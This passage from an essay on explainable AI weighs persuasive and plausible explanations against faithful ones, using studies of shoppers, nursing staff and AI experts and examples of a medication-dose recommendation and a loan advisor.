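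Persuasiveness and support for decisions could both appear on this list because the AI had classified every review correctly, so anyone the explanations persuaded got the right answer. If the AI had been wrong, a more persuasive explanation would have led to worse decisions. The method has no rule for choosing between the two objectives when they conflict.

The ratings could hardly have revealed such a conflict, because satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99 and trust was almost as closely related to both. Participants seem to have based most of their ratings on one general impression, with mental effort as the main exception. A designer who measured six objectives this way could learn little more than which version people liked.

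Stating objectives also stops designers from deciding afterwards what an explanation was for, as Naveed and colleagues point out. Critics could then question the stated objectives. A lender that listed persuasiveness, for example, would have to say what it wanted to persuade applicants to do and why that would be good for them.

### Faithfulness against plausibility

Faithfulness was not among the six objectives. Naveed and colleagues argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of an AI's output, and they designed their explanations to follow shoppers' reasoning instead of the AI's. One explanation was that a reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. Shoppers could find both statements in the review and decide whether they were suspicious, even if the AI had not used them.

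*From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general case for this approach. It proposes "Explanatory AI", which would use language models to answer the question "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" Such a system would put how well an explanation fits the user's situation and knowledge (contextual plausibility) ahead of how strictly it matches the algorithm.

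Their main reason is that an accurate technical explanation is useless to someone who can't understand it. They also cite research on teaching suggesting that people often learn more from a slightly simplified account. In interviews at German care facilities, six nursing staff with different levels of qualification wanted help that suited the individual patient and sounded like advice from a colleague, and none of them asked how the model worked.

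This is weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter to the staff. They described what they needed before the system existed, so they never had to act on a plausible explanation that was false. The researchers also noted that some caregivers felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation" even without fully understanding the system. This could be a reason to use plausible explanations or a reason to be wary of them.

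An example from the 2025 version shows how easily a plausible explanation can replace the real reasons. An AI recommends lowering the dose of a patient's blood pressure medicine. The technical explanation lists the contributions of age (+0.12), recent blood pressure (−0.08) and kidney function (+0.15). In the friendlier explanation, the dose should fall because the patient's blood pressure has been good and her kidneys are weaker. This explanation omits age, the second-largest factor. It also lists blood pressure as the first reason for lowering the dose, although blood pressure counted against doing so if the signs have their usual meaning. A nurse relying on this explanation who noticed that the blood pressure readings were out of date would misjudge how the error had affected the advice.

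The journal version, accepted in September 2026, adds interviews with six AI experts, some of whom raised this kind of danger. One warned that a false explanation could be "more fatal" in critical medical uses. Another thought the risk grew as explanations moved further from the model, because nobody could trace where the information came from.

Meske and colleagues responded by separating plausibility from faithfulness to the model, factual truth and agreement with professional knowledge. They allow an explanation to leave out details, and to leave out more when less is at stake, but never to give reasons that the model's decision does not support. They still favour plausibility over exhaustive detail, but they no longer accept a false reason because it is plausible.

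By this standard, the loan advisor could write "your debts and missed payments counted most against you". This is true, although it leaves out income and time in the job. The advisor could not repeat the false claim in the earlier rationale that borrowing was "high for your income". It could add that lenders worry about debt because repayments leave less money for emergencies, as long as it presented this as background and not as the model's reason.

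This effectively makes faithfulness a minimum standard and uses plausibility to choose among the explanations that meet it, much as Dembinsky and colleagues recommend. Faithfulness is still hard to check for complex models, because they have no formula like the toy advisor's that anyone can compare an explanation with. Dembinsky and colleagues note that when an explanation looks odd, people can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. A lender that makes odd explanations more plausible may therefore hide faults in its model.

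How accurate the explanation must be also depends on how the applicant uses it. They may read it once to decide whether to apply and again, months later, to dispute a refusal. Disputing a decision is a form of auditing, the task for which Liao and colleagues' participants rated faithfulness highest. A lender that writes one explanation for both purposes should therefore make it accurate enough for a dispute.
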